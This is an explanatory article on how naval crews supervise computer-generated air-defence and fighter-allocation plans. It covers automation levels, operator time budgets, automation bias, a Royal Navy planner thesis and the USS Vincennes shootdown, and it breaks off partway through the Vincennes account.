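# Supervisory control in naval combat management systems: operators who check machine-generated defence plans

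## What a combat management system does and what it means to supervise one

A combat management system is the software and consoles that connect a warship's sensors, weapons and operators. It combines data from the radars, sonars, cameras and radio receivers into one plot of nearby ships and aircraft, and links that plot to the guns, missiles and decoys. In *Role of cognition in a future naval combat management system*, written for Canada's defence research agency, Ponsford (2018) describes the system as an aid to thinking that helps a crew assess a situation, plan a response and replan when the situation changes.

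In air defence, a computer can plan which threats to engage, with which weapon and when, and a human then accepts, changes or rejects the plan. In this arrangement, called supervisory control, the human sets goals for the computer, monitors it and corrects it, while the computer handles the moment-to-moment work. Navies adopted it because aircraft and missiles became too fast and too numerous for people to plan against by hand. It guards against a bad plan only if the human can recognise one before the missile arrives.

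### An air attack, step by step

When an anti-ship missile flies towards a frigate, the ship's radar receives a series of echoes, and the software has to decide whether they come from a real object or from waves, rain or birds. This is harder in some seas than in others. The Swedish manufacturer Saab developed its 9LV combat management system for the Baltic, where, as Tim Fish reports in Asian Military Review, the software has to pick targets out of heavy clutter and merchant traffic.

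Once the software attributes the echoes to one object, it opens a track, a running record of that object's position, movement and assigned identity. Each radar sweep updates the track, and other sensors add to it. For example, a radio receiver may pick up the missile's own homing radar, and the system must then determine whether that signal and the radar echo come from the same object. If it gets this wrong, the crew may see two tracks for one missile, or a single track that combines two missiles.

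Operators and software then identify the track as friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. They use its speed, height and route, any radio signals it gives off, and identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query to which friendly aircraft reply automatically. A missing reply proves little, since a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder won't reply either. *Three Simulation Models of Naval Air Defense*, a study from the US Naval Postgraduate School, notes that faster and more agile missiles make air-defence crews prone to confusing the identities of tracks.

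The ship also shares its tracks with others, and together they compile the recognised maritime picture, a plot of the contacts in an area and their identities. According to UK Defence Journal, engineers fitting out the operations room of the British aircraft carrier HMS Prince of Wales had to make the ship's computers combine data from her own sensors, her aircraft, other ships and friendly forces ashore. A shared picture can warn a frigate of a missile that its own radar cannot yet detect, but it can also spread one ship's wrong identification to every other ship in the group.

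Once the system has a picture of the surrounding tracks, it ranks them by the danger they pose, a step called threat evaluation. *TEWA decision support*, a review of the field, distinguishes a target's capability from its intent. Capability covers the target's weapons and sensors, how many others fly with it, and how close it is to whatever the ship is defending, all of which are fairly straightforward to assess. Intent is harder to assess because deciding whether an aircraft means harm is often subjective, and the software can only infer it from behaviour such as velocity. This is not a problem for a missile already in flight, but the ranking of an aircraft that has turned towards the ship may depend on a guess about its intent.

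Weapon assignment then matches defenders to threats, usually with a formula that weighs the danger of each threat against the chance that each weapon will stop it. The result is an engagement plan that sets out which defender engages which threat, when and where. For the frigate, the plan might be to fire two long-range missiles now, hold the gun and decoys in reserve, and turn to port so that the superstructure does not block the launcher. Saab says that 9LV recommends ship headings of this kind, as well as threat rankings and alternative engagement plans.

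An operator or the software then fires. After the predicted time of interception, the crew and the software check whether the track has vanished, slowed or continued. If it has continued, the sequence begins again with less time to respond.

### The operations room, before and after the computer

The crew do this work in the operations room, the compartment from which they fight the ship. The US Navy calls it the combat information center. One officer, called a principal warfare officer in the Royal Navy and a tactical action officer in the US Navy, directs the fight on the captain's behalf. Operators sit around that officer. Some compile the air, surface and underwater pictures, some listen for hostile radars or control friendly aircraft, and others manage the missiles and guns. On most modern ships, any of them can use any function from any console.

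Before the 1960s nearly every link between those people was manual. In *No Damned Computer is Going to Tell Me What to DO*, Boslaugh recalls the methods the US Navy still used in 1954. He is a retired captain who worked in the project office that replaced them. Sailors picked blips off a radar screen by eye and marked them on a plotting table. From successive marks they calculated an aircraft's course and speed by hand, then wrote these beside the track with its height, identity and number. Each ship watched one wedge of the sky and read its tracks to the other ships over voice radio. In the operations room, sailors in headsets copied everything onto a sheet of edge-lit plexiglass in grease pencil. They stood behind the sheet and wrote in mirror image so the officers directing fighters and guns could read it from the front.

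The plotting method had coped, sometimes barely, with the massed air attacks of the Second World War, but jets flew almost twice as fast as the aircraft of that war. Exercises in the early 1950s convinced senior US officers that no plotting team could keep up with a few hundred raids from all directions, a conclusion the Navy kept top secret. In response, the Navy developed the Naval Tactical Data System, a shipboard computer network that combined radar, sonar and communications data. It entered service in the early 1960s, according to the Computer History Museum's *Managing the Threat*.

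In 1962, several captains due to receive the system came to the project office to object. They said that no computer would tell them what to do, least of all fire their nuclear-tipped missiles, and that they would go to sea with the system switched off. The engineers answered that it was an aid to the captains' judgement and would never fire by itself.

Manual plotting let an officer watch a track grow mark by mark, which gave him a sense of how it was moving and how shaky the reports behind it were. Nobody in the 1950s had much reason to value this. A finished plan on a screen shows much less of that history. Crews have also shrunk, so fewer people are there to check the computer's output. Leonardo, an Italian manufacturer, told Asian Military Review that the bridge of the Italian Navy's newest patrol ships needs four combat-system operators where a conventional bridge had seven.

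### Supervisory control

The theory of this kind of work comes from Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a primer for the US Army on automated air defence, gives his definition: one or more operators continually program a computer and receive information from it, and the computer connects, through its own sensors and effectors, to the process under control. Sheridan was thinking about spaceflight, where a controller on Earth cannot steer a distant spacecraft directly because each signal takes minutes or hours to arrive. He therefore proposed putting part of the control on board. Warships divide control in the same way because their operators, though close enough to the weapons, are too slow to control them directly.

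In Sheridan's scheme, two layers of computers separate the operator from the process being controlled. The operator gives orders to a "human-interactive" computer and gets advice from it. That computer communicates with a "task-interactive" computer, which controls the process. On a frigate, the first is roughly the console with its planning software, and the second is the set of computers that aim the launchers and guide the missiles. In normal operation, the operator never works with the second layer directly and sees the outside world only as the first layer displays it.

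Sheridan identified five functions that stay with the human in any system: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. He arranged them in nested loops. The innermost loop is monitoring, which leads back to itself because anything odd on the display prompts the operator to look further. The next loop runs from intervening back to teaching. An operator who rejects an engagement plan usually has to give the computer new input, perhaps a sector into which it must not fire or a corrected identity for a track. The outermost loop runs from learning back to planning. After an attack, or more often an exercise, the crew revise their idea of how the system behaves and decide how to use it next time, including which ships it should protect first and which kinds of track it may engage without the crew's approval.

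The outer loops take place hours or months before an attack, and the inner loop takes place during it. The person who set the priorities a week before the attack may have had more influence over the plan than the person who approves it, although the popular image of a human "in the loop" usually refers only to the inner loop.

### How much the computer does

Sheridan thought that nearly all systems lie between manual and automatic, though people tend to describe them as one or the other. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, introduced a scale to describe where a system falls. The later version that Hawley and colleagues reproduce has the following ten levels of automation.

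| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the human does everything |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of possible actions |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves (approval mode) |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts (veto mode) |
| 7 | Acts, and always tells the human afterwards |
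| 8 | Acts, and tells the human only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the human only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the human |

Levels 5 (approval) and 6 (veto) matter most for engagement plans. They can show an operator the same plan on the same screen, but they differ in what happens if the operator does nothing. If the operator is too distracted, doubtful or overloaded to respond, the ship holds fire in approval mode and shoots in veto mode. Approval mode therefore risks letting a real missile through, while veto mode risks an attack on something harmless. Neither is safer in general, and a captain's preference would depend on whether the ship faces many missiles or is operating among many airliners.

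Saab says that 9LV, in its fully automatic air-defence setting, can initiate a firing in under a second and needs only the operators' permission to fire. This is level 5 automation. The computer has finished everything else before the operators have read even one line, so any time they spend thinking directly delays the firing.

A single level for a whole ship leaves out a lot, though. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided what a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage can have its own level. A frigate might detect and track at level 10, rank threats at level 7 and fire at level 5. Calling it a "level 5 ship" would mislead anyone who wanted to know what the operator had personally checked.

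In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)*, a Naval Postgraduate School project, Jones, Kress and colleagues (2020) split a complete engagement, from first search to final assessment, into 17 steps. They scored the risk of handing each step to a computer and used the score to set its level of automation. Collecting data, detecting objects and updating tracks got level 10, as did nominating engagement options, since a nomination does not fire a weapon. Classifying and locating the target got level 7, and prioritising targets, attacking and attacking again got level 5. The two steps the team rated riskiest, judging how close friendly forces are and choosing the method of attack, got level 3, where the computer offers a short list and a human picks.

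This division of labour is less cautious than it looks in one respect. The operator approves an attack at level 5, but by then the computer has already classified the target at level 7, notifying the operator only after doing so. The approval is therefore not an independent check on the classification unless the operator goes back and looks at the evidence.

Jones and colleagues also found the division too slow against a Chinese DF-21D missile, which leaves 9.72 minutes between detection and impact in their scenario. The risk-based levels took longer than that, and they concluded that the defender would have to accept more risk and automate further. That result deserves some caution, because nobody timed an operator. The team estimated that a human working unaided takes about 3.4 minutes per step. They got this figure from the 58.7 minutes' warning of a Chinese drone, which an early-warning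 radar detects more than 4,800 km away, by dividing that time evenly among the 17 steps. A trained crew may be far quicker. The project lists measuring how long people really need as future work.

### A time budget

Simple arithmetic can show how much time a ship's operator would have. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration.

Suppose that the radar detects an incoming missile at 25 km, and that the defenders must hit it by the time it is 5 km away. Twenty-five kilometres is about as far as a radar mounted 20 m above the water can see a missile skimming 3 m above the waves, because the curve of the Earth hides anything lower or further off. The ship's interceptor flies at 900 m/s. Tracking the missile and planning the engagement take 15 seconds. The time left for the human is what remains of the missile's 20 km run after subtracting the interceptor's flight and those 15 seconds:

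time for the human = (25,000 − 5,000) / missile speed − 5,000 / 900 − 15

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Missile flies from 25 km to 5 km | 66.7 s | 22.2 s |
| Interceptor flies out to 5 km | 5.6 s | 5.6 s |
| Tracking and planning | 15 s | 15 s |
| Left for the human | 46.1 s | 1.7 s |

Tripling the missile's speed cuts the operator's share by a factor of nearly 28, because the other two items do not shrink. Jones and colleagues list Russia's Kalibr at the equivalent of 268 m/s, its Moskit at 1,029 m/s, and the US Navy's SM-2 interceptor at 1,200 m/s. At these speeds, the same budget leaves the operator 55 seconds against the Kalibr and about a quarter of a second against the Moskit.

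If one missile is approaching, 46 seconds is enough time for the operator to look at a track's history, ask a colleague a question and reject a plan. If four arrive together and the operator checks each engagement in turn, each gets less than 12 seconds. The 46-second estimate is also generous because it is based on a missile that flies straight at constant speed and a launcher that responds instantly, and it includes no time for a second shot if the first misses.

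Earlier warning gives the operator more extra time than a faster interceptor or faster planning. A faster interceptor can add at most 5.6 seconds, the current interceptor's flight time. Cutting planning time from 15 seconds to 5 adds 10 seconds, which raises the operator's time from 1.7 seconds to nearly 12. If a helicopter or another ship reports the fast missile at 50 km, the operator gains almost 28 seconds but must rely on that platform's track.

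Automated planning can give the person who checks the plan more time, and this is the best argument for having it. But against the fast missile at a range of 25 km, only 1.7 seconds remain, which is too little for much judgement in either approving or vetoing the plan. The crew therefore have to make any real decision earlier, in Sheridan's planning and teaching stages, when they settle which tracks the system may engage and under what conditions.

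### The irony of automation

A supervisor needs more than time. Hawley and colleagues sort the problems of the job into two groups, skill decay and loss of situation awareness. Skill decay is the loss of an ability that automation has left unpractised. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what comes next.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of the second problem. Bainbridge observed that designers automate a task because they think the human unreliable, then ask the same human to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Skills fade without use, so an expert operator who has spent long enough monitoring may become an inexperienced one. The operator also tends to have to take over when something has gone wrong and the task is harder than usual.

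An operator's knowledge of the current situation also fades. In the plants Bainbridge wrote about, manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over at once has no time to do this and acts on minimal information. The naval equivalent is an operator who looks up from one track to find a complete plan for another, with 46 seconds to judge it.

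Watching a machine is also difficult. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. An accurate computer makes this worse because it gives the operator fewer reasons to look. It also encourages automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without weighing the evidence against it.

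Bainbridge's examples come from process plants and aircraft cockpits, and they fit a warship imperfectly. An operator approving a stream of plans has more to do than someone watching a steady dial, and navies drill their crews. But drills take time, and automation adds to the training needed. Hawley and colleagues point out that crews must now train for both automatic and manual operation, while the automatic mode takes away their daily practice in the manual one. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. Few sailors serving now have probably plotted an air battle in grease pencil.

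Bainbridge also raised a difficulty that practice does not remove, and she called the supervisor's task impossible because of it. If the computer plans because it can consider more factors more quickly than a person can, then no person can check in real time that it has followed its rules correctly. The supervisor can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. And if the computer is there because human judgement was inadequate for the task, it is unclear why that judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

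Bainbridge thought a partial solution was to make the computer decide by methods, and at a pace, that the operator can follow, even where a different method would be technically more efficient. For a warship, that might mean a planner that considers fewer combinations of weapons, or builds its plan in the order an officer would. The crew would then accept a somewhat worse plan so that they could check it. Even then, checking adds to their workload. Bainbridge describes a 1980 study by Ephrath in which people performed worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's answer as well.

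## A Royal Navy planner for defending a force with aircraft

In the late 2000s, a British defence research programme on autonomous systems produced an algorithm that could plan the work of the fighters protecting a group of warships. Thoms's doctoral thesis at the University of Bath, *Human centric systems engineering* (2009), considers how the Royal Navy might put the algorithm aboard the Type 45, its air-defence destroyer. It examines which crew members would have to understand the computer's plan before anyone acted on it, and what each would need to see.

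Attacking aircraft give a crew more time than missiles do. If radar detects bombers 300 km away flying at 250 m/s, they take 20 minutes to arrive, while a missile that appears 25 km away at 300 m/s takes less than a minute and a half. The fighters need much of those 20 minutes to reach the bombers, but the crew still have minutes to think. Defence with aircraft therefore suits human checking fairly well, except that more people have to do it.

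### Dividing the sky into sectors

The fighters fly a combat air patrol, in which some circle at a station away from the ships and others wait on deck at short notice. One person cannot plan for all of them at once, so at the time of the thesis the Navy divided the sky into sectors and assigned each one to a ship. That ship controlled a share of the fighters and used them against whatever entered its sector.

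This method works poorly when attackers come from one direction, as they tend to. If three ships control four fighters each and twelve bombers arrive in a single sector, four fighters face all twelve bombers while the other eight patrol sectors with none. The four soon run out of missiles, and the ships have to shoot down the remaining bombers themselves.

Pooling the fighters would help, but Thoms expected that a person in charge of the pool would send the nearest fighter to each attacker without considering how many missiles each fighter carries. If the attackers outnumber the fighters, this also leaves some attackers unopposed, and they may be out of reach by the time the first fights end.

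A computer can plan several engagements in a row for each fighter and allow for differences in missiles and remaining fuel. The plan may give three tasks to one fighter and none to another, or send fighters across each other's paths. It may require a pilot to fly past one hostile aircraft to reach another, although pilots naturally engage anything hostile within range of their sensors. Thoms thought people would probably find such plans unintuitive.

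Under the manual method, the plan existed only in the team's heads, so nobody could look at it. The officers had to talk until each had roughly the same idea of who would engage what, which took time and left room for misunderstanding. It also pushed them towards simple tactics that everyone could grasp quickly, and Thoms pointed out that an enemy can anticipate these more easily. This predictability is a drawback of Bainbridge's suggestion that a computer should decide by methods its operator can follow.

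### What goes into the algorithm and what comes out

Papadakos, Rustem and Tzallas-Regas developed the algorithm at Imperial College London and presented it in 2008. According to Thoms, it needs the following information, and the ship's computers can supply only some of it.

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Area to defend | Combat management system |
| Position, speed and direction of every threat and fighter | Combat management system |
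| Priority of each threat | Commanding officer and anti-air warfare commander |
| Missiles and flying time left on each fighter | Data link, or a fighter controller's estimate |
| Results to expect when each type of fighter meets each type of threat | Officers' tactical knowledge |
| What the plan should optimise | Commanding officer |

For each pairing of fighter and threat, the kill table lists four expected results: the chance of a kill, the number of missiles the fighter will probably fire, the time it needs to try again after a miss, and its chance of survival. The table is fairly small because an opponent has a limited number of aircraft types. Its entries also depend on the skill of the opponent's pilots, since a well-trained pilot is harder to shoot down than a poor one in the same aircraft.

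The algorithm can minimise the number of threats that reach the defended area, the time taken to defeat them all, the number of missiles fired or the number of fighters lost. These objectives can lead to quite different plans. If a second wave is likely, for example, a commander may accept a slower defence that saves missiles.

For each fighter, the plan gives the expected number of missiles, the probability of success and a list of engagements, each with a threat, a time and a place. Suggesting a single plan like this is level 4 automation on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

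### The arithmetic of weapon assignment

The Imperial algorithm has to fix times and places as well as targets, but a simpler standard formula contains the central problem. Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, write it as follows:

minimise Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Here Vⱼ is the value of threat j, meaning how important it is to stop it. The probability that defender i destroys threat j is pᵢⱼ, and xᵢⱼ is 1 if the plan sends defender i against threat j and 0 otherwise. Each defender gets one threat. The product (Π) is the probability that a threat survives every defender assigned to it. The sum (Σ) adds those probabilities across all threats, weighted by value.

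Suppose there are two fighters and two threats. Fighter A destroys threat 1 with probability 0.8 and threat 2 with probability 0.7. Fighter B destroys threat 1 with probability 0.7 and threat 2 with probability 0.2. There are four possible plans, and the last two columns give the total the formula minimises.

| Plan | Threat 1 survives | Threat 2 survives | Total, threats equal | Total, threat 1 worth four times as much |
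|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against 1, B against 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| A against 2, B against 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Both against 1 | 0.06 | 1.0 | 1.06 | 1.24 |
| Both against 2 | 1.0 | 0.24 | 1.24 | 4.24 |

The obvious plan sends A, the better fighter, against threat 1, where it has its best chance, and leaves threat 2 to B. On average, one threat gets through. The best plan sends A against threat 2 and B against threat 1, which cuts the average to 0.6. The switch makes A slightly less effective but B much more effective.

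An officer may well think this plan is a mistake, because A is not attacking the threat it is most likely to destroy. The planner chose this assignment because B has a 0.2 chance of destroying threat 2, but that engagement does not appear in the plan. The officer therefore has to go back to the kill table to check the plan.

If B's true chance against threat 2 is above 0.6, the obvious plan is better, and at 0.65 it would let through 0.55 threats. The computer's plan would still let through the predicted 0.6, so this error does little harm. An error in an engagement that the plan does use can be worse. If A's true chance against threat 2 is 0.2 instead of 0.7, the computer's plan lets through 1.1 threats, nearly twice the predicted number.

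In the last column of the table, an officer has made threat 1 worth four times as much as threat 2, and the best plan sends both fighters against threat 1 and none against threat 2. The arithmetic is correct, but the plan would unpleasantly surprise a commander who meant only that threat 1 was more urgent. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Norkin, 2026) adds a limit on each threat's chance of survival, for cases where a low average is not enough. With a limit of 0.5 in this example, the only permissible plan sends fighter A against threat 2 and fighter B against threat 1, whatever the priorities.

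The formula also assumes that the defenders succeed or fail independently, so it multiplies 0.2 by 0.3 to get 0.06 for two fighters against threat 1. If the same decoy would fool both fighters' missiles, the true figure is higher.

Thoms warned that the Imperial algorithm was sensitive to its inputs: a small change in one of them could produce a very different plan with little change in the overall chance of success. In the example, if an officer revises B's chance against threat 2 from 0.59 to 0.61, both fighters get new targets, but the expected number of threats that get through falls only from 0.60 to 0.59. A crew who saw the plan change this much could easily conclude that something important had happened in the battle.

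Plans used to be very hard to calculate. According to *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026), researchers proved the problem NP-complete, meaning no known method can solve every large case quickly. But good methods now solve most cases of a useful size almost at once. The fastest method that Pytlak and colleagues tested took 3 milliseconds for five weapons and five threats, 23 milliseconds for a hundred of each, and about three minutes for 10,000 of each.

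These times are for a single round of firing. A perfect plan for several rounds would have to allow for every combination of threats that might survive, and that number doubles with each extra threat. Pytlak and colleagues avoid this by solving the problem again after each round with the remaining weapons and threats. They assume in their experiments that no new threats appear between rounds, whereas Thoms expected attacks to come in waves.

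Thoms measured the planner's speed as the time needed to create a plan, understand it and get it approved. The computer can shorten only the creation step much further.

### Who runs the planner and who approves the plan

Seven people in a Type 45's team had a role in defending the force with fighters. Thoms took their duties from a 2001 Ministry of Defence document and worked out what each would need to know.

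| Role | Part in the plan | What the person must understand |
|---|---|---|
| Commanding officer | Releases fighters for the battle and approves the plan | Whether the plan will probably work, where both sides' aircraft will end up, and what will be left for later attacks |
| Anti-air warfare commander | Plans the force's air defence and directs the air battle | When and where each engagement happens, what each fighter can do afterwards, and what would call for a new plan |
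| Principal warfare officer | Fights the ship and deals with threats the fighters miss | Which threats the plan leaves over, and when the ship can fire without endangering the fighters |
| Anti-air warfare officer | Shares the tasks among the fighter controllers | How to divide the tasks, and when to start planning the ship's own engagements |
| Fighter controller | Passes tasks to the pilots and reports on their aircraft | Which aircraft to task, when and where |
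| Air co-ordinator | Directs aircraft that have no part in the plan | Where every aircraft will be and who controls it |
| Force marshal | Manages aircraft joining or leaving the force | Where the fighting will be, so as to route other aircraft safely |

Thoms proposed that the anti-air warfare commander should run the planner. This officer already decided when the force needed a new plan and followed the state of each fighter, which a commanding officer in combat would be too busy to do. But Thoms expected the anti-air warfare commander to have a very high workload even without the planner, because the officer had so much information to handle. Using the planner would add the work of entering the problem and checking the answer. In Ephrath's experiment, people performed worse with a computer's help for a similar reason.

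The commanding officer is legally responsible for the ship and the aircraft under its command, and approves the engagement plan. The officer has already shaped that plan by deciding which fighters to release and whether to save time, missiles or aircraft. Holding back four fighters for a second wave, for example, may change the plan more than anything the officer could say after seeing it.

Approval also depends on information from other people. If a fighter has no data link, its controller estimates how many missiles and how much fuel it has left and enters the estimate into the computer. The algorithm uses the estimate as if it were a known value, and the commanding officer sees only a probability of success, with no indication that it is based partly on a guess.

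The officers need to check different things before approving a plan. The commanding officer may be satisfied that it will stop most of the attackers, while the principal warfare officer can see that the few it misses will arrive just as friendly fighters are flying through the ship's field of fire. A single display with an "accept" button would not suit either officer especially well.

Thoms's account of these needs is based on limited evidence, because only one former holder of any of the seven roles was available for interview. This was a retired anti-air warfare officer who had helped define the Type 45's requirement for force planning. The other six descriptions rely on that officer's knowledge and the official list of duties. The analysis also covers only one ship. A pooled plan would direct fighters that other ships used to control, and Thoms left open how those ships would receive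 the plan or object to it.

### What the crew could lose

Thoms predicted that a crew who had seen the planner work would tend to "let the machine get on with it". This is close to automation bias, and it would be dangerous because the algorithm solves only the problem someone has given it. If the rules of engagement change, or what looked like a bomber turns out to be a fighter, a person has to notice and enter the problem again. This is harder in long operations, because the computer can go on producing valid plans for days, but tired people make more mistakes setting up the problem and are less likely to realise that a plan is out of date.

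The planner also accounts only for the current attackers and fighters, while the commanding officer has to think about the next wave and the rest of the operation. A plan may stop every attacker but leave all the fighters out of missiles and on the wrong side of the force.

Another risk is skill decay. Under the manual method, officers could not plan without knowing how well each of their fighters would do against each enemy type. The algorithm takes this information from the kill table, so officers have less reason to learn it. Thoms feared that they would lose both the knowledge and the ability to apply it. They would then be unable to check the inputs that matter most to the plan.

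An earlier chapter of Thoms's thesis compares submarine tracking on two classes of British warship, the older Type 42 destroyer and the Type 23 frigate. The destroyer used seven people: an anti-submarine warfare officer, a chief petty officer, three sonar operators and two sonar controllers. With better signal processing and automatic tracking, the frigate needed only three.

On the destroyer, the team kept the underwater picture by hand on a plotting table. When they lost contact with a submarine, they drew a circle around its last position to show the furthest it could have gone. A submarine capable of 25 knots, for example, could be anywhere within 12.5 nautical miles after half an hour. As they updated the plot, the sonar operators and the chief argued about what the submarine was doing, and the officer in charge overheard them. An experienced operator could tell that a submarine was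 slowing down from a change in the sound of its propeller.

The frigate's combat management system showed the last few sonar returns for each track and a straight line projecting its course. The automatic processing did not pick up the change in propeller sound. The person compiling the picture had to walk over to the sonar display to see it, and in poor conditions was busy joining broken tracks by hand. The longer history of a submarine's movements, which helps reveal its intent, existed only in the memory of two people. If an air attack distracted the officer in charge, the screen did not show what had happened in the meantime.

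The automation cut the number of people needed by more than half, and an alarm could alert an operator to a new contact, so nobody had to watch an empty screen for hours. Thoms suggested putting the circles back and letting operators call up a longer track history, both modest changes. An outside reviewer called them obvious, which made Thoms wonder why nobody had included them when the automation went in.

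This case supports the concern about the fighter planner, but less strongly than a successful prediction would, because specialists already knew about the frigate's problems when Thoms applied the method to it. The evidence is expert observation, and Thoms's expert on the older ships was her father, a retired Royal Navy anti-submarine instructor. Security rules kept performance figures out of the thesis, so it doesn't measure whether the frigates tracked submarines less well overall.

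### A wrapper around the algorithm

Thoms proposed to leave the algorithm unchanged and surround it with extra software, which the thesis calls a wrapper. The anti-air warfare commander would use the wrapper to set up the problem, and the rest of the team would use it to examine the plan.

Before approval, officers could run the plan forward faster than real time, watch the aircraft move and see the probability of success in each engagement. They could do this together to reach a common understanding, or separately to answer their own questions. The principal warfare officer might stop the simulation when the surviving attackers come within range of the ship, while the commanding officer skips to the end to see what is left. The wrapper would also mark points where the crew might need to replan.

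Once the battle began, the software would overlay the plan on the live plot of tracks so the crew could see where events departed from it. Thoms advised against changing a pilot's task during a fight, because a pilot taking in new orders is more vulnerable. A new plan should instead change the tasks that come next.

After a battle, the crew would replay a recording of it and compare it with the plan. One of them, probably the anti-air warfare commander, would then update the kill table. Thoms meant this to counter skill decay as well as improve the figures, because officers who maintain the table have to keep thinking about its contents.

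These functions would help operators catch different mistakes. The fast-forward simulation could expose a plan that does not suit the situation, such as one that leaves no fighters near the ships when a second wave is due. It would be much less useful for finding a wrong entry in the kill table. If the simulation takes its probabilities from the same table as the algorithm, it will show the same success the algorithm predicted. The live overlay might reveal the error, but only after the fighters were committed.

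The debrief is the best place to find such errors, but finding them would take a lot of data. If a fighter's true chance of a kill is 0.6, an estimate from ten engagements has a standard error of about 0.15. The crew could hardly tell 0.5 from 0.7, a difference large enough to change the best plan in the example with two fighters. Few navies fight ten air battles against the same type of aircraft, so most of the entries would have to come from exercises, trials and intelligence. Officers would need to know which entries rest on good evidence, and they can't judge that from the probability alone.

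### The human-factors study

A human-factors team was working on the same algorithm at the same time, and MacLeod reported the team's results in 2008. According to Thoms, the team had to find out how a user should work with the algorithm, and how to ensure that the user understood a plan well enough to approve it and act in time. The Type 45's combat-system lead briefed the team, and the team saw the algorithm running.

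The team reviewed general problems of automation, including trust, human error and the possibility that legal responsibility for a decision would deter officers from using the algorithm. They also interviewed two fighter controllers, because the combat-system engineers had named them as the planner's users. But fighter controllers pass tasks to pilots and follow the aircraft assigned to them; they do not plan the defence of a force. Thoms writes that none of the engineers, human-factors specialists or controllers noticed the mismatch.

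The choice of user affected the advice. The team recommended a simple demonstration with few controls, automatic entry of the input data and a limit on where each fighter could operate. The limit came from the old sector method, which the algorithm was supposed to replace. The proposed display also showed only the first two legs of each fighter's route. That might suit a controller directing a pilot, but a commanding officer needs to see where the fighters will finish. After a review with Thoms, the team also recommended rehearsing the plan at faster than real time.

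Thoms concluded that her method, which took 15 days to apply, had found requirements that the human-factors team had missed. Her point about the fighter controllers is convincing, since a team can't learn what the right users need by interviewing the wrong ones. The overall comparison is less convincing because Thoms was judging her own method against a rival. She also criticised the team for recommending further prototypes instead of supplying a solution, but a prototype would have shown whether either set of ideas worked.

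The study changed the programme's plans. The programme made the anti-air warfare officer the intended user, a role that falls between the fighter controller and the anti-air warfare commander, whom Thoms had recommended. It also commissioned another human-factors study on how to involve the rest of the team.

Thoms never built the wrapper or tested the design with users, and acknowledged that its effectiveness was "open to conjecture". An independent reviewer judged from the written design that it would probably work better than the version then under evaluation. The Royal Navy has since tried another weapon-assignment aid, SYCOIEA, at sea. For the fighter planner, nobody measured how long officers would take to understand a plan or how often they would notice that one of its inputs was wrong.

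## USS Vincennes and the US Navy decision aids that followed

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The crew thought they were firing at an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them, but the airliner was climbing, and the ship's computers had recorded its altitude correctly throughout.

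Vincennes had Aegis, a combat management system built around a radar that can follow many aircraft at once. The crew, not Aegis, identified the airliner as a fighter and proposed shooting it down. But they were also supervising an automated picture of the air around them, and failed to notice that it contradicted what they were telling each other. The Navy responded with a research programme on how officers judge tracks, and later tested consoles that prepared much of the crew's work for them.

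### Seven minutes in the Strait of Hormuz

The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs the shootdown from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony. At 10:13 local time, Vincennes and a frigate opened fire on Iranian gunboats. Four minutes later the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, from an airfield used by both civil and military aircraft. Vincennes's radar detected it 47 nautical miles (87 km) away, heading almost straight for the ship.

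At about 10:20, the operator in charge of identification saw an IFF reply in Mode II, which only military aircraft use. The reply carried the code 1100, which US intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. He reported a possible F-14 over the internal voice circuit, and another operator labelled the track "F-14" on the large screens.

The reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. When an operator selected a track, the IFF equipment began listening for replies from the track's range, but that range did not update as the track moved. The operator left the range set near the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The weather that day also let radio signals travel unusually far, so a reply from the airfield could reach the ship.

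The crew told the task force commander they would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. He agreed, but told them to warn it first. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge him. By then one of the ship's two main guns had jammed. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other to bear, throwing books and loose equipment off the consoles.

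Rogers did not fire at 20 nautical miles because the crew had detected no radar signals that would confirm a fighter. He waited until the aircraft was 10 nautical miles away, which gave the crew about another minute and a half. During that time, after the aircraft passed 15 nautical miles, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed track data to the ship's decision-makers, began wrongly reporting that it was descending. Two missiles hit it as it climbed through 13,500 feet.

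| | Recorded by the ship's computers | Reported or remembered by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | Mode III, code 6760, throughout | Mode II, code 1100 |
| Altitude at about 15 nautical miles | 11,000 ft | 7,700 ft |
| Altitude near launch | 12,950 ft, rising | 7,800 ft, falling |
| Speed near launch | 385 knots | 445 knots |

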